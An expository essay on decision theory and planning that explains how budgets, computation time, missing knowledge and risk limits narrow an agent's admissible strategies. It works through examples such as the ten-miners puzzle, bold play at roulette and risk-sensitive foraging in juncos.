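That breakthrough came in 2026, when Lu, Xiao and Fang proved in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* that these games can be solved in polynomial time if the number of positions where the next move is random is fixed. This includes deterministic games, which have no such positions. The result also applies to energy games with one resource because the two decision problems are equivalent in polynomial time, as Soleymani and Farina (2026) explain in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*. The running time of Lu and colleagues' algorithm grows very quickly with the number of random positions, but Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic mean-payoff games that does not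 require this number to be fixed.

Handling several resources is still hard. *The Complexity of Multi-Mean-Payoff and Multi-Energy Games* proves that deciding whether any starting stock would be enough is coNP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case. Deciding whether a particular starting stock is enough is harder. According to *Fixed-Dimensional Energy Games are in Pseudo-Polynomial Time* (2015), the time needed can grow doubly exponentially, or exponentially if the number of resources is fixed at four or more. Models in which stocks only run down between refills are easier. *Efficient Controller Synthesis for Consumption Games with Multiple Resource Types* (2012) gives polynomial-time methods for these when certain parameters, including the number of resources, are fixed.

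An analyst can include many places and actions but should keep the list of resources short. The analyst can leave out any resource that could never run out before the others.

### Which limit binds

The slack in a limit is the amount left over when the agent follows its plan. The shadow price of a resource is the gain in the objective from one more unit of it. In *Constraints and Slackness Reasoning Exercises*, Wentworth illustrates both with a chemical reaction that needs one mole of salicylic acid and one of acetic anhydride for each mole of aspirin. With one mole of acid and two of anhydride, an extra mole of acid produces another mole of aspirin, but an extra mole of anhydride produces nothing. Wentworth calls the acid limit taut and the anhydride limit slack, and advises anyone who wants more aspirin to ignore the slack one.

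The advice holds only near the starting point. After the extra mole of acid, there are two moles of each ingredient, and adding more of just one produces nothing more. Wentworth notes that real reactions may not run to completion, in which case a little more of either ingredient helps somewhat.

For the traveller, the objective is the chance of arriving by 18:00.

| Budget | Best chance | Best option |
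|---|---|---|
| €0 | 0.40 | Hitch-hike |
| €30 | 0.80 | Bus |
| €50 | 0.80 | Bus |
| €55 | 0.95 | Ask, then drive |
| €155 | 0.95 | Ask, then drive |
| €450 | 0.98 | Taxi |

Going from €50 to €55 raises the best chance of success by 0.15, or 0.03 per euro. The next €100 does not raise it further. With €100, the traveller who asks and drives has €45 left over, and money does not limit the chance of success.

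Because the options are discrete, testing the effect of one extra euro can mislead. A traveller with €30 spends all of it on the bus, but even another €20 would not buy a better option. It is more useful to work out how much more the traveller would need for the next improvement, which here is €25. It also helps to try relaxing other limits. With €50 and a 10% risk limit, no option is admissible, but either another €5 or a 20% risk limit would make one admissible.

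Shadow prices are easiest to find when quantities vary smoothly and both the objective and the limits are linear. Linear programming then gives the best plan and a price for each limit, which is zero for any limit with slack. Polynomial-time methods for these problems have existed for decades, but the number of arithmetic steps could depend on how many digits the data contained. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts describes OpenAI's November 2026 solution, which removes that dependence.

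A limit on one resource can also be expressed in terms of another. *Efficient Controller Synthesis for Consumption Games with Multiple Resource Types* considers vehicles that need both fuel and time. It calculates how much time detours to gas stations add by comparing the least time needed with an ordinary tank to the least time needed with an imaginary tank that never empties. If the two times are nearly equal, a bigger tank would save little time.

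Market prices can show which resource is scarce across a whole economy. *Constraints and Slackness as a Worldview Generator*, also by Wentworth, considers the hypothesis that medieval and Renaissance China had less capital relative to labour than Europe did. If so, returns on investment should have been higher in China, and workers there should have done more of the jobs that machines did in Europe, across many industries. Wentworth does not test this. A reader objects that the comparison works only if both societies wanted growth, and mentions Karl Popper's description of Sparta as a state that valued stability above all. The objection is a good one, because a shadow price is always relative to an objective, and extra capital is worth nothing to a government that does not want what capital can produce.

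### Time and computation

Deciding what to do also uses resources. Suppose the rover's computer needs 1 unit of charge to calculate N. A rover that starts with 6 units has 5 when the calculation finishes and can no longer visit the viewpoint. A rover that starts with 5 has 4 left and cannot complete its task, though it could have done so by skipping the calculation and driving straight to the rock. The test for open actions should therefore use the charge that will remain after the calculation.

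Bratman and colleagues point out that the world can change while an agent deliberates, so that its conclusions no longer apply. In their account, the agent's existing plans reduce how much it has to deliberate. Someone who plans to attend a meeting does not have to consider every possible way to spend that hour. A quick check discards options that conflict with the plan, and the agent deliberates only about the rest. The check has to take much less work than deliberation or it saves nothing, and a check that simple may let through an option that conflicts with the plan or discard one that does not.

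Bratman and colleagues give the example of Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie arrives with a new tube for a broken display and finds that the old tube is repairable. After a complicated comparison, Rosie decides to repair it, which is slightly better than replacing it. But replacing it straight away would have let Rosie start the next job sooner, and that was worth more than the improvement. In another case, the only problem is that the contrast is turned down. Turning it up is so much cheaper than fitting a new tube that reconsidering is clearly worthwhile. Bratman and colleagues argue that no design can get every such case right, because an agent that reconsiders more often misses fewer opportunities but wastes more time.

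In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian apply the limit on computation to whole strategies. They call a strategy feasible for a machine if some program on that machine produces each action at the right moment. This is stricter than being computable, which requires only that a program eventually gives the answer. A chess program could in principle search every line of play to the end and choose the best move, but it would run out of time first, so "always play the best move" is not a strategy open to it. They call an agent bounded-optimal if no other program its machine could run would do better in its environment.

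Their simplest results concern an agent with several ways of making the same decision. Suppose one method takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2 on average, a second takes 5 seconds and gives one worth 0.5, and a third takes 7 seconds and gives one worth 0.7. If the agent knows it has 10 seconds, it should use the third. If it knows it has 6, it should use the second. Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the agent has to act on the best answer it has by then. The third method has only a 30% chance of finishing before the deadline, so using it alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Using the second alone is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and so is running all three in order, fastest first. The third method is therefore a worse choice than the second when the deadline is uncertain, even though it is the best choice when the agent knows it has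 10 seconds.

Choosing how long to think is a further calculation that also uses resources. The statistician I. J. Good proposed that agents should maximise expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating. Russell and Subramanian object that finding the best deliberation for a decision can be harder than making the decision. They avoid a regress of deliberating about how to deliberate by choosing one program in advance for all the situations the agent will face. This moves much of the work to the designer, who still has to find the program. Russell and Subramanian show how to find it for simple cases such as a mail-sorting machine, which must direct each letter to a bin before the next one arrives, but they do not know the best program for chess on an ordinary computer.

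## Removing actions that need knowledge the agent lacks

Someone who has forgotten the combination of a safe is physically able to dial it, but "dial the right combination" is not a strategy open to them, because they don't know which numbers to dial. The computer scientist Robert Moore (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, used this example to criticise planning programs that assumed complete knowledge. These programs treated a goal as achievable whenever the agent was physically able to perform some action that would achieve it.

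In Moore's analysis, the agent has to know what action to take, and a description of the action may not be enough. "Dial the combination" and "dial 32-14-7" can describe the same action, but only someone who has the second description can carry it out. Similarly, a robot that can move any block anywhere cannot obey "move my favourite block back to its original position" unless it knows which block and position the speaker means.

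Moore's definition of what an agent can achieve covers two cases. In the simple case, the agent knows which action the description refers to and knows that performing it would achieve the goal. This is too strict for plans with several steps, because an agent can learn things on the way, so in the second case the agent needs to know only what to do first and that it will then be able to reach the goal with the rest of the plan. For example, someone with the combination written on a folded piece of paper can open the safe by reading the paper and then dialling.

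### Acting alike in situations that look alike

The set S(I) in the definition of the admissible set contains only strategies that the agent has enough information to follow. Such a strategy, which logicians call uniform, prescribes the same action in any two situations the agent cannot tell apart. In the notation of *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023), a strategy σ is uniform if σ(q) = σ(q′) for every such pair of situations q and q′.

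This requirement removes most strategies even in small problems. Suppose there are four possible situations and three actions, each available in every situation.

| What the agent can tell apart | Separate choices | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| All four situations | 4 | 3⁴ = 81 |
| Only two groups of situations | 2 | 3² = 9 |
| Nothing | 1 | 3 |

An agent has one attempt to open a safe with 1,000 possible combinations. If it can see the combination, it has 1,000¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, since it can choose what to enter separately for each possible combination, and exactly one of these strategies opens the safe in every case. If it cannot see the combination, it has only 1,000 strategies, each of which opens the safe in one case out of 1,000.

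Memory can increase the number of situations an agent can tell apart. Someone who has counted doors from the entrance can tell which of two identical doors they are beside, while someone who has just woken up there cannot. The action also has to be possible in every situation the agent cannot rule out, a condition that *Strategically knowing how* (2017) includes in its definition of a strategy.

### Planning without observation and with it

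In conformant planning, the agent observes nothing while it acts, so it needs one fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every starting point it considers possible. *A logic of goal-directed knowing how* (Wang, 2016) gives the example of a person who is at one of two neighbouring places on a floor and doesn't know which. Going up leads to safety only from the right-hand place, and going right twice only from the left-hand one. Going right and then up works from both, so the person can reach safety without finding out where they started.

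Contingent planning lets the agent make observations as it acts and use them to choose its next action. *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* (2019) defines a contingent problem as a conformant one plus a sensor model, which specifies what the agent may observe in each state after each action. The robot that inspects a part before deciding whether to ship it is following a contingent plan.

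Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, works out how hard it is to decide whether any plan is certain to reach the goal. In each case below, the problem is as hard as any in its complexity class.

| Planning problem | Class | What the class allows |
|---|---|---|
| Known start, predictable actions | PSPACE | Memory that grows polynomially |
| Unpredictable actions, agent always sees the state | EXP | Time that grows exponentially |
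| No observation (conformant) | EXPSPACE | Memory that grows exponentially |
| Partial observation (contingent) | 2-EXP | Time that grows doubly exponentially |

Much of the extra difficulty comes from tracking every state the agent might be in. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 possible states but 2¹⁰²⁴ sets of states. The complexity classes measure difficulty relative to the size of a compact description of the problem, such as a list of those ten facts. *A Dynamic Epistemic Framework for Conformant Planning* (2016) shows that conformant planning is in PSPACE if the input lists every state separately.

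These results assume a risk limit of zero. If a plan only has to succeed with some probability strictly between 0 and 1, and the agent observes nothing, the problem is undecidable, meaning no program can give the right answer in every case. Rintanen explains that a longer plan may have a higher chance of success, and there is no general way to calculate the maximum length worth considering. A budget removes this obstacle if every action uses at least some fixed amount of it. Only finitely many plans then fit within the budget, so a program could check them all, though perhaps not in a reasonable time.

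### Knowing that some plan works and knowing which one

Wang used a logic based on conformant planning to define knowing how to do something. The formula Kh(ψ, φ) means that the agent knows how to achieve φ given ψ. It is true if there is a sequence of actions that the agent can always complete from every state where ψ holds, and that always ends in a state where φ holds.

Whether an agent knows how to reach its goal depends on the order of "there is" and "every". Suppose a patient's symptom has two possible causes, and each has a medicine that cures it but kills a patient with the other cause. The doctor knows that for every cause there is a medicine that works. But there is no medicine that works for every cause, so the doctor does not know how to cure the patient. If K means "the agent knows that" and φ(x) means "treatment x works", the doctor has K∃x φ(x), knowledge that some treatment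 works, but lacks ∃x Kφ(x), a treatment that the doctor knows to work. Philosophers call these the de dicto and de re readings, respectively.

The condition ψ is there because people can know how to do things they cannot do now. A pianist with a broken arm still knows how to play, and a chef who has run out of sugar still knows how to make a cake, though baking one is not feasible without that resource. Conversely, a person who happens to buy the winning lottery ticket had the ability to win but did not know how to, because they could not guarantee the result.

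Wang's plans are fixed sequences, so they exclude cases where the agent learns what to do partway through. *Strategically knowing how* therefore allows plans with branches. In its example, a doctor wants to relieve a patient's pain but doesn't know whether the patient has an allergy. Pills are sure to work if the patient doesn't have the allergy but may do nothing if the patient does. Surgery is sure to work if the patient has the allergy and isn't an option otherwise. The doctor can test for the allergy and then choose, and so knows how to relieve the pain. Without the test, the doctor would know that some treatment works but not which one.

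Knowing how to do each of two things does not imply knowing how to do both at once. Someone may know how to get drunk and how to drive without knowing how to drive when drunk. But an agent that knows how to get from p to r and from r to q can do one after the other, so it knows how to get from p to q, as Wang (2015) proves in *A Logic of Knowing How*.

Neither logic uses probabilities, so knowing how to reach a goal corresponds to a risk limit of zero. If the first cause were 95% likely and the doctor accepted a 10% risk of failure, giving the first medicine would be admissible, even though the doctor would not know how to cure the patient in Wang's sense.

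### Comparing sources of information

An agent that learns to tell more situations apart keeps every strategy it had. Many real sources of information are unreliable and don't simply divide situations into finer groups, but a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell covers them too. Blackwell proved it in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) without limiting the number of possible results.

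QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states that everyone who maximises expected utility can do at least as well with one signal as with another, whatever they are deciding, if and only if the second signal is a garbled version of the first. "Garbled" means that someone who had only the first signal could imitate the second by adding random errors.

Suppose one road report is always right and another is right 80% of the time. A traveller with the reliable report could imitate the other by reversing its answer at random one time in five, so no traveller is better off with the unreliable report. If both were free and instant, a traveller would arrive by 18:00 with probability 0.96 by following the reliable report and 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.768 by following the unreliable one. To keep the risk of not arriving by 18:00 within 10% by following a report, the traveller needs one that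 is right at least 93.75% of the time, since 0.9375 × 0.96 = 0.90.

*A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* (2017) states the theorem as a claim about options, which is closer to the admissible set. An agent has a larger set of ways to match its actions to the state of the world if and only if its information is better in Blackwell's sense. The chance of meeting a threshold goal depends on that match, so an agent that switches to a better source can still achieve any chance of success it could achieve before, although it may have to choose at random between actions. This holds if the new source takes no extra resources to use and nobody else behaves differently because the agent has it.

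The theorem also shows that if neither of two sources is a garbled version of the other, each is better for some decision, so there is no general ranking between them. For example, a road report helps a driver choose a route and a fog forecast helps a passenger decide whether to fly, so which traveller is better informed depends on what they are deciding.

### Ten miners in two shafts

Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, and flood water is rising. The rescuers think the two shafts equally likely and have enough sandbags to block only one. If they block the shaft with the miners in it, all ten survive. If they block the other shaft, all ten drown. If they block neither, the water spreads between the shafts and one miner drowns.

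*What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988) describes a version with three floodgates. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) gives the version with sandbags. The table shows how many miners each act saves.

| Act | Miners in A | Miners in B | Chance of saving at least nine | Chance of saving all ten | Average saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
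| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

If the goal is to save at least nine for certain, the only admissible act is to block neither shaft. If the goal is to save all ten for certain, no act is admissible. If the rescuers accept a 50% risk of failing to save all ten, blocking either shaft is admissible and blocking neither is not. A rescuer who maximised the chance of saving all ten would also gamble on a shaft. Few people would approve of that gamble, so "save all the miners" poorly describes what most rescuers want. They presumably want to save as many as they can. A rescuer who maximised the average number saved would block a shaft only if more than 90% sure that the miners were in it.

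On one popular account of ability, you can do whatever you would succeed in doing if you tried. Schwarz, in *An argument against conditional accounts of ability*, uses the miners to argue against this account. Rescuers who tried to save all ten would have to pick a shaft arbitrarily, so the account makes their ability depend on which shaft they would happen to pick. Under the uniformity requirement, they have no strategy that saves all ten in both cases, even though one of the acts open to them would save them all.

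### Whether "ought" follows the facts or the evidence

Philosophers disagree about what the rescuers ought to do. Objectivists hold that an agent ought to do whatever is best in light of all the facts, known and unknown, so if the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block shaft A. Subjectivists hold that an agent ought to do what is best in light of what it knows, so the rescuers ought to block neither shaft.

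Kolodny and MacFarlane object that objectivism does not help someone decide what to do. The philosopher G. E. Moore had answered this kind of objection by saying that people can justifiably say they ought to do what is probably best. That reply fails for the miners, because the rescuers are certain that blocking neither shaft is not the best act given all the facts. It is also doubtful in simpler cases. A driver should not speed through a blind intersection just because there is probably no car coming, though speeding might be all right if the worst possible result were hitting a puddle.

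The objection to subjectivism comes from advice. Suppose someone who knows that the miners are in shaft A hears the rescuers conclude that they ought to block neither shaft. The adviser could naturally reply, "No, you ought to block shaft A." If what the rescuers ought to do depended only on what they knew, the adviser would be wrong, because they had reasoned correctly from their evidence.

Many philosophers conclude that "ought" has an objective sense and a subjective sense. Parfit takes this view and argues that people who are deciding should aim at what is subjectively right, even though in his version of the case that act is certain to be objectively wrong. Kolodny and MacFarlane reply that the adviser and the rescuers would then be talking past each other, when they seem to disagree. They add that two senses would not be enough. Suppose another adviser doesn't know where the miners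 are but knows from how the water will flow that blocking shaft A will save exactly nine wherever they are, and that any other act will save either all ten or none. "You ought to block shaft A" would be good advice, although it follows neither from all the facts nor from what the rescuers know.

Kolodny and MacFarlane's own, more radical solution is to deny that we can always infer Q from P and "if P, then Q". They do this to avoid the conclusion that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts. That conclusion seems to follow because the miners are in either A or B, and it seems true that if they are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and that if they are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. Dowell, in *Contextualist Solutions to Three Puzzles about Practical Conditionals*, defends a less drastic solution in which the meaning of "ought" depends on the context. Kolodny and MacFarlane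 object to such views that good advice can come from someone nobody expected, so the relevant evidence would have to include any evidence that anyone might have. The rescuers could not then tell what they ought to do.

An analyst can work out an agent's options without settling this dispute, because the definition of the admissible set specifies whose information to use. If the goal is to be certain of saving at least nine people, the only admissible action is blocking neither shaft given the rescuers' information, and blocking shaft A given the second adviser's. The analyst should use what the rescuers know when predicting their actions, and everything the analyst knows when advising them.

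The analyst also has to distinguish specific descriptions of acts from general ones. The blog post *monotonicity and inadvisable oughts* (2020) argues that "you objectively ought to block a shaft" does not follow from "you objectively ought to block A or you objectively ought to block B", because someone can block a shaft by blocking the wrong one. Similarly, someone can dial a combination that doesn't open the safe.

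### When finding out is a required step

The value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do by learning something before it chooses. We calculate it by taking the best result the agent could get after each possible answer, averaging these results according to how likely the answers are, and subtracting the best result it could get without asking. Learning the miners' location raises the average number saved from nine to ten, so the information is worth one life. Searching for them would not be worthwhile if the delay drowned more than one miner on average.

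Information is useful to an agent only if it could change the agent's decision. Suppose a lookout identifies the right shaft 80% of the time. Blocking the shaft the lookout names would save eight miners on average, fewer than the nine saved by blocking neither. Rescuers who want to save as many as possible should therefore ignore this lookout. They would need one who is right more than 90% of the time.

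Finding something out is required if every admissible strategy includes it. With €100, the traveller does not have to ask which road is open, because taking the train is also admissible. If the trains stop, or the traveller has at least €55 but less than €80, asking and then driving is the only admissible strategy. Asking nearly doubles the chance of success for a traveller who would otherwise pick a road at random, but adds only 0.03 for one who could take the train.

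With €100, the traveller could pay up to €50 for the answer and still afford the drive. But if the answer cost more than €30, asking and driving would cost more than the €80 train, so a traveller who wanted the cheapest admissible option would take the train.

Whether to ask also depends on how sure the traveller already is that the mountain road is open, as the table shows. Asking and then driving gives a 0.95 chance of arriving in time, whatever the probability that the road is open.

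| Probability that the mountain road is open | Chance if the traveller takes it without asking | Admissible at a 10% risk limit | Asking raises the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.480 | No | Yes |
| 90% | 0.864 | No | Yes |
| 95% | 0.912 | Yes | Yes |
| 99.5% | 0.955 | Yes | No |

At 95%, a traveller who accepts any admissible option can save €5 by not asking, while one who maximises the chance of arriving should ask. At 99.5%, neither should ask, because the delay from asking lowers the chance of arriving more than the answer raises it.

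An enquiry also requires knowledge. Robert Moore gives the example of litmus paper, which turns red in acid. To learn from it that a solution is acidic, an agent has to know that someone carried out the test, what colour the paper is now, and how the colour depends on the acidity. Someone who walks into a room and sees red litmus paper on a table learns nothing about the solution. The agent also has to know that the test did not change the acidity, or it will learn only whether the solution was acidic before the test. Similarly, a report that the coast road was open at noon is of little use to a traveller who will reach it at three if the road often closes in the afternoon.

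### False beliefs

Robert Moore points out that an agent generally needs true beliefs to achieve its goals, because believing that an action will work does not make it work. An admissible set calculated from false beliefs can include actions that are bound to fail and omit actions that would succeed.

Suppose the traveller is certain that the mountain road is open, but it is closed and the coast road is open. The traveller calculates that the mountain road gives a 0.96 chance of arriving in time and the coast road gives none, when the true chances are zero by the mountain road and 0.96 by the coast road. A false belief about resources can have the same effect. A traveller who has €70 but believes they have €100 may set out for the station to take a train they cannot afford. Someone who has never heard of the bus won't consider it, even when it is their only option. An observer who doesn't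 know about such mistakes may also misread the traveller's goal.

False certainty can be worse than ignorance because it removes the reason to ask. A traveller who knows that either road could be open can see that the enquiry is worth €5. One who is certain that the mountain road is open expects asking to lower the chance of success from 0.96 to 0.95, so it looks like a waste of time and money. If that traveller allowed even a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of success without asking would fall to about 0.94, and asking would look worthwhile. Moore points out that people who don't know something may not know that they don't, since someone with a false belief usually takes it for knowledge.

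## Removing actions that carry too much or too little risk

A strategy can fit the agent's budget and knowledge and still fail too often. The last condition on an admissible strategy therefore limits its chance of failure to δ, which control engineers call a chance constraint. The traveller already knows each option's chance of success and only has to check that it is at least 1 − δ. A plan with many steps is harder to check because each step can fail. Some goals also require risk, so an agent that plays safe cannot reach them.

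### Limits on the chance of failure

Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, describe a planning program for small self-flying aircraft. In their example, a passenger wants to fly from Provincetown to Bedford, spend a few minutes over a scenic area on the way, and avoid a storm and a no-fly zone. The passenger accepts at most a 1% chance of missing the scenic area or the destination, and at most a 0.0001% chance of entering the storm or the no-fly zone. The shortest route runs right beside the storm and the zone, so a small gust could push the aircraft into one of them. The program leaves a margin wide enough to keep that risk within the passenger's limit, which makes the flight longer.

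Many planning programs instead attach a large penalty to failure and search for the plan with the lowest average cost. Ono and colleagues object that this cannot guarantee any particular limit on the risk of failure. Suppose the traveller counts a late arrival as a loss of €100. The bus then costs 30 + 0.2 × 100 = €50 on average, and asking and driving costs 55 + 0.05 × 100 = €60, so the traveller takes the bus and accepts a 20% risk. Asking is cheaper only if the penalty is above about €167, which the traveller could not know without doing the calculation.

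With €100 to spend, the traveller has these options at different levels of strictness.

| Required chance of arriving by 18:00 | Options left | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0 | None |
| 95% | 1 | Ask, then drive |
| 90% | 2 | The train as well |
| 75% | 3 | The bus as well |
| 45% | 5 | The two blind drives as well |
| 40% | 6 | Hitch-hiking as well |

Moving the bar changes the set of options only when it passes some option's chance of success. Any bar above 80% and up to 92% leaves the same two options, so a traveller doesn't need to decide between 85% and 90%. The choice between 90% and 93% does matter, because the train, at 92%, meets only the lower bar. If 92% is a rough estimate, the train's actual chance of success may be below even 90%.

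A common error is to set a limit that no action meets, such as zero risk. Ono and colleagues point out that zero risk is often impossible, since there is usually some chance of a disturbance large enough to ruin any plan. Doing nothing does not help, because a traveller who stays at home is certain to miss the deadline. When no action meets the limit, the analyst should report the best available chance of success, here 95%, and what would improve it. A traveller who insists on 98% needs €450 for the taxi, and one who insists on 99% has to change the goal, the limit or the list of options.

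### Sharing a limit among the steps of a plan

A risk limit for a whole plan has to cover every way the plan can go wrong. The usual tool is Boole's inequality, which states that the chance of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. If a plan has ten steps and the agent accepts a 5% chance of failure overall, it can allow each step a 0.5% chance of failure.

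The inequality holds however the failures are related, but their relation determines how far the bound exceeds the actual risk. If the ten failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9%, just under the bound of 5%. If all ten steps would fail together from a single cause, such as a storm, the chance is only 0.5%, and the agent may be rejecting plans that are safe enough.

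The shares do not have to be equal. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) calls the list of shares a risk allocation and requires only that they add up to no more than the total allowed. Suppose a drone flies nine legs over open water, each with a 0.1% chance of failure, and one leg through a narrow gap, with a 4% chance. The risk for the whole flight is at most 4.9%, which is within a 5% limit, but a rule of 0.5% per leg would forbid the gap. Ono and colleagues criticise equal shares as over-cautious. Their program chooses the shares along with the route, so it can accept more risk on one stretch and less on another.

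Applying the plan's whole risk limit to each step is a more dangerous error. If each of ten steps has a 5% chance of failure, the plan fails about 40% of the time when the failures are independent, and up to 50% of the time when they are not.

The same error can arise when an agent replans. Suppose a plan may carry a 5% risk of failure, with 4% allotted to the first step and 1% to the second. After the first step succeeds, the agent might reason that nothing has gone wrong yet and allow itself the full 5% for the second. An agent with this policy fails with probability 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 8.8%. To keep the overall risk to 5%, it has to count the risk it already took in the first step.

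An analyst should also ask whether the risk limit applies to each action or to the whole series. A traveller who accepts a 10% risk of being late on each of 20 independent trips has about an 88% chance of being late at least once. That may be acceptable, but not if the traveller would lose their job for being late once.

### When a goal rules out caution

With a threshold goal, falling slightly short is as bad as falling far short, so a safe action that reliably falls slightly short is useless. Rescuers who had to save all ten miners would have to gamble on a shaft instead of taking a safe action that would save almost all of them.

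The standard mathematical example comes from Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage. A gambler has $100, needs $200, and can bet only on red at an American roulette wheel, where 18 of the 38 pockets are red. A win pays the amount staked. A gambler who stakes everything at once reaches $200 with probability 18/38, or 47.4%.

Now suppose the gambler bets $1 at a time until reaching $200 or running out. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, derives the chance of getting from x dollars to a dollars with $1 bets. If p is the chance of winning a bet and q = 1 − p, it is

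((q/p)ˣ − 1) / ((q/p)ᵃ − 1).

With x = 100 and a = 200, this simplifies to 1 / (1 + (20/18)¹⁰⁰), or about one in 37,650. The same formula works for larger bets if we count the money in units of one bet. The last column of the table shows what happens if the gambler wins 20 times in 38 instead.

| Size of each bet | Chance of reaching $200 at 18/38 | Chance of reaching $200 at 20/38 |
|---|---|---|
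| $100 | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| $50 | 44.8% | 55.2% |
| $25 | 39.6% | 60.4% |
| $10 | 25.9% | 74.1% |
| $1 | 0.003% | 99.997% |

With an 18/38 chance of winning each bet, a gambler loses about 5.3 cents per dollar staked on average. A gambler who stakes the whole $100 on one bet therefore loses $5.26 on average. By another of Siegrist's formulas, a gambler who bets $1 at a time makes about 1,900 bets on average, which means staking about $1,900 in all and losing almost the whole $100 on average.

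Dubins and Savage called their strategy bold play. The gambler always stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less, so a gambler with $150 who needs $200 stakes $50. Schweinsberg (2018), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, states their theorem. If the chance of winning is below one half, no strategy has a higher chance of eventually reaching the target than bold play. The theorem assumes that

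- the gambler cares only about reaching the target;
- each bet pays even money and has the same chance of winning, whatever happened before;
- the gambler may stake any amount up to everything they have;
- there is no deadline.

Random's *Optimal Strategies*, part of an online course in probability, shows that a strategy is optimal if no single different bet, followed by a return to the strategy, ever raises the chance of success. Bold play passes this test when the chance of winning each bet is one half or less. So if a roulette player with $100 will only accept a chance of failure below 52.6%, no strategy for reaching $200 is acceptable.

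Bold play is not always the only best strategy, so a gambler maximising the chance of reaching $200 does not always have to make the largest possible bet. With $75, the gambler can stake all of it to try for $150, or stake just $25 to try for $100 and then stake all $100. If the $25 bet loses, the gambler stakes the remaining $50 to try for $100 again. Both strategies give a 34.2% chance of reaching $200.

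Bold play may not be optimal if the casino limits bets or if the odds depend on how much money the gambler has. Suppose the limit is $60 and a gambler with $98 wants to reach $200. Bold play stakes $60. If that bet loses, the gambler has $38, and three wins in a row lead to $76, $136 and $196, just short of the target. A gambler who stakes $58 instead and loses has $40, and three wins lead to $80, $140 and $200. The smaller stake is therefore better when the chance of winning each bet is small enough. Schweinsberg proves that for some betting limits, bold play is not optimal at any chance of winning below one half.

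When the chance of winning is 20/38, the gambler should make the smallest bets the casino allows, because favourable odds are more likely to produce an overall gain across many small bets. If the casino sets no minimum, no strategy is best, since a smaller bet always does slightly better. Dubins (1998) shows that for whole-dollar bets, betting $1 at a time remains optimal when the odds vary, provided the chance of winning never falls below one half. For a gambler who does not know the odds, and so does not know whether to make large or small bets, Berry, Heath and Sudderth (1974), in *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability*, found strategies that are nearly optimal whatever the chance of winning.

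Whether a goal favours caution depends on the situation as well as the goal. J. Dmitri Gallow finds that randomly chosen desires tend to favour acts that leave less to chance, but we can't infer from this what a gambler who needs $200 should do.

### The energy-budget rule

Biologists have applied similar reasoning to animals looking for food. Suppose a small bird needs 50 units of energy by dusk to survive the night. It can spend the day in either of two patches that give the same amount on average. Daily totals are normally distributed, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2 in the steady patch and 10 in the variable one.

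| Average in both patches | Chance of 50 units, steady patch | Chance of 50 units, variable patch |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.6% | 31% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 55 | 99.4% | 69% |

The variable patch has more unusually good days and more unusually bad ones. A bird needs a good day to survive if the average is too low, but has only bad days to fear if the average is high enough. The energy-budget rule therefore predicts that an animal will prefer variable food when it expects to fall short and steady food when it expects to have enough. A hungry bird could do better in a variable patch even if its average were lower. A variable patch averaging 43 units would give the bird a 24% chance of survival, against 0.6% in the steady patch that averages 45.

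The ecologist Thomas Caraco and two colleagues published the first test in 1980, using yellow-eyed juncos, a small songbird. As *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes it, one feeder always gave the same number of seeds, and the other gave a number that varied but had the same average. The birds preferred the steady feeder when they had plenty of energy and the variable one when they were short of it.

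*Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)* (Caraco, 1981) reports a fuller test with four birds of a related species. In a typical experiment, one dish held 3 seeds and the other was equally likely to hold none or 6. Each bird first made 24 visits to learn what the dishes offered, then chose between them 25 times. Caraco counted 18 or more choices of the same dish as a preference. A bird needed another 602 seeds after nine in the morning to get through the next night. Caraco varied how long the bird then went without food and how fast it could eat afterwards.

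| Energy budget | Hours without food | Seeds per hour afterwards | Seeds by lights-out | Experiments | Preferred constant | Preferred variable | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 120 | 900 | 34 | 26 | 2 | 6 |
| Balanced | 2 | 90 | 585 | 30 | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| Negative | 4 | 60 | 270 | 20 | 0 | 19 | 1 |

These results fit the rule closely, but the method had a flaw. Kacelnik and Bateson (1996) point out in *Risky Theories* that Caraco's early experiments kept the feeding rate constant by making the birds wait longer after a larger reward, so the variable dish varied the waiting time as well as the number of seeds. The longer waits also meant that a hungry bird could not make up its shortfall by choosing that dish, so at best the birds were following a rule that would have helped them in the wild. Caraco and colleagues removed the flaw in 1990 by changing the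 temperature instead of the feeding rate. Yellow-eyed juncos chose between 4 seeds and an even chance of 1 or 7. They preferred the variable option at 1°C, when they needed more energy to keep warm, and the constant one at 19°C.

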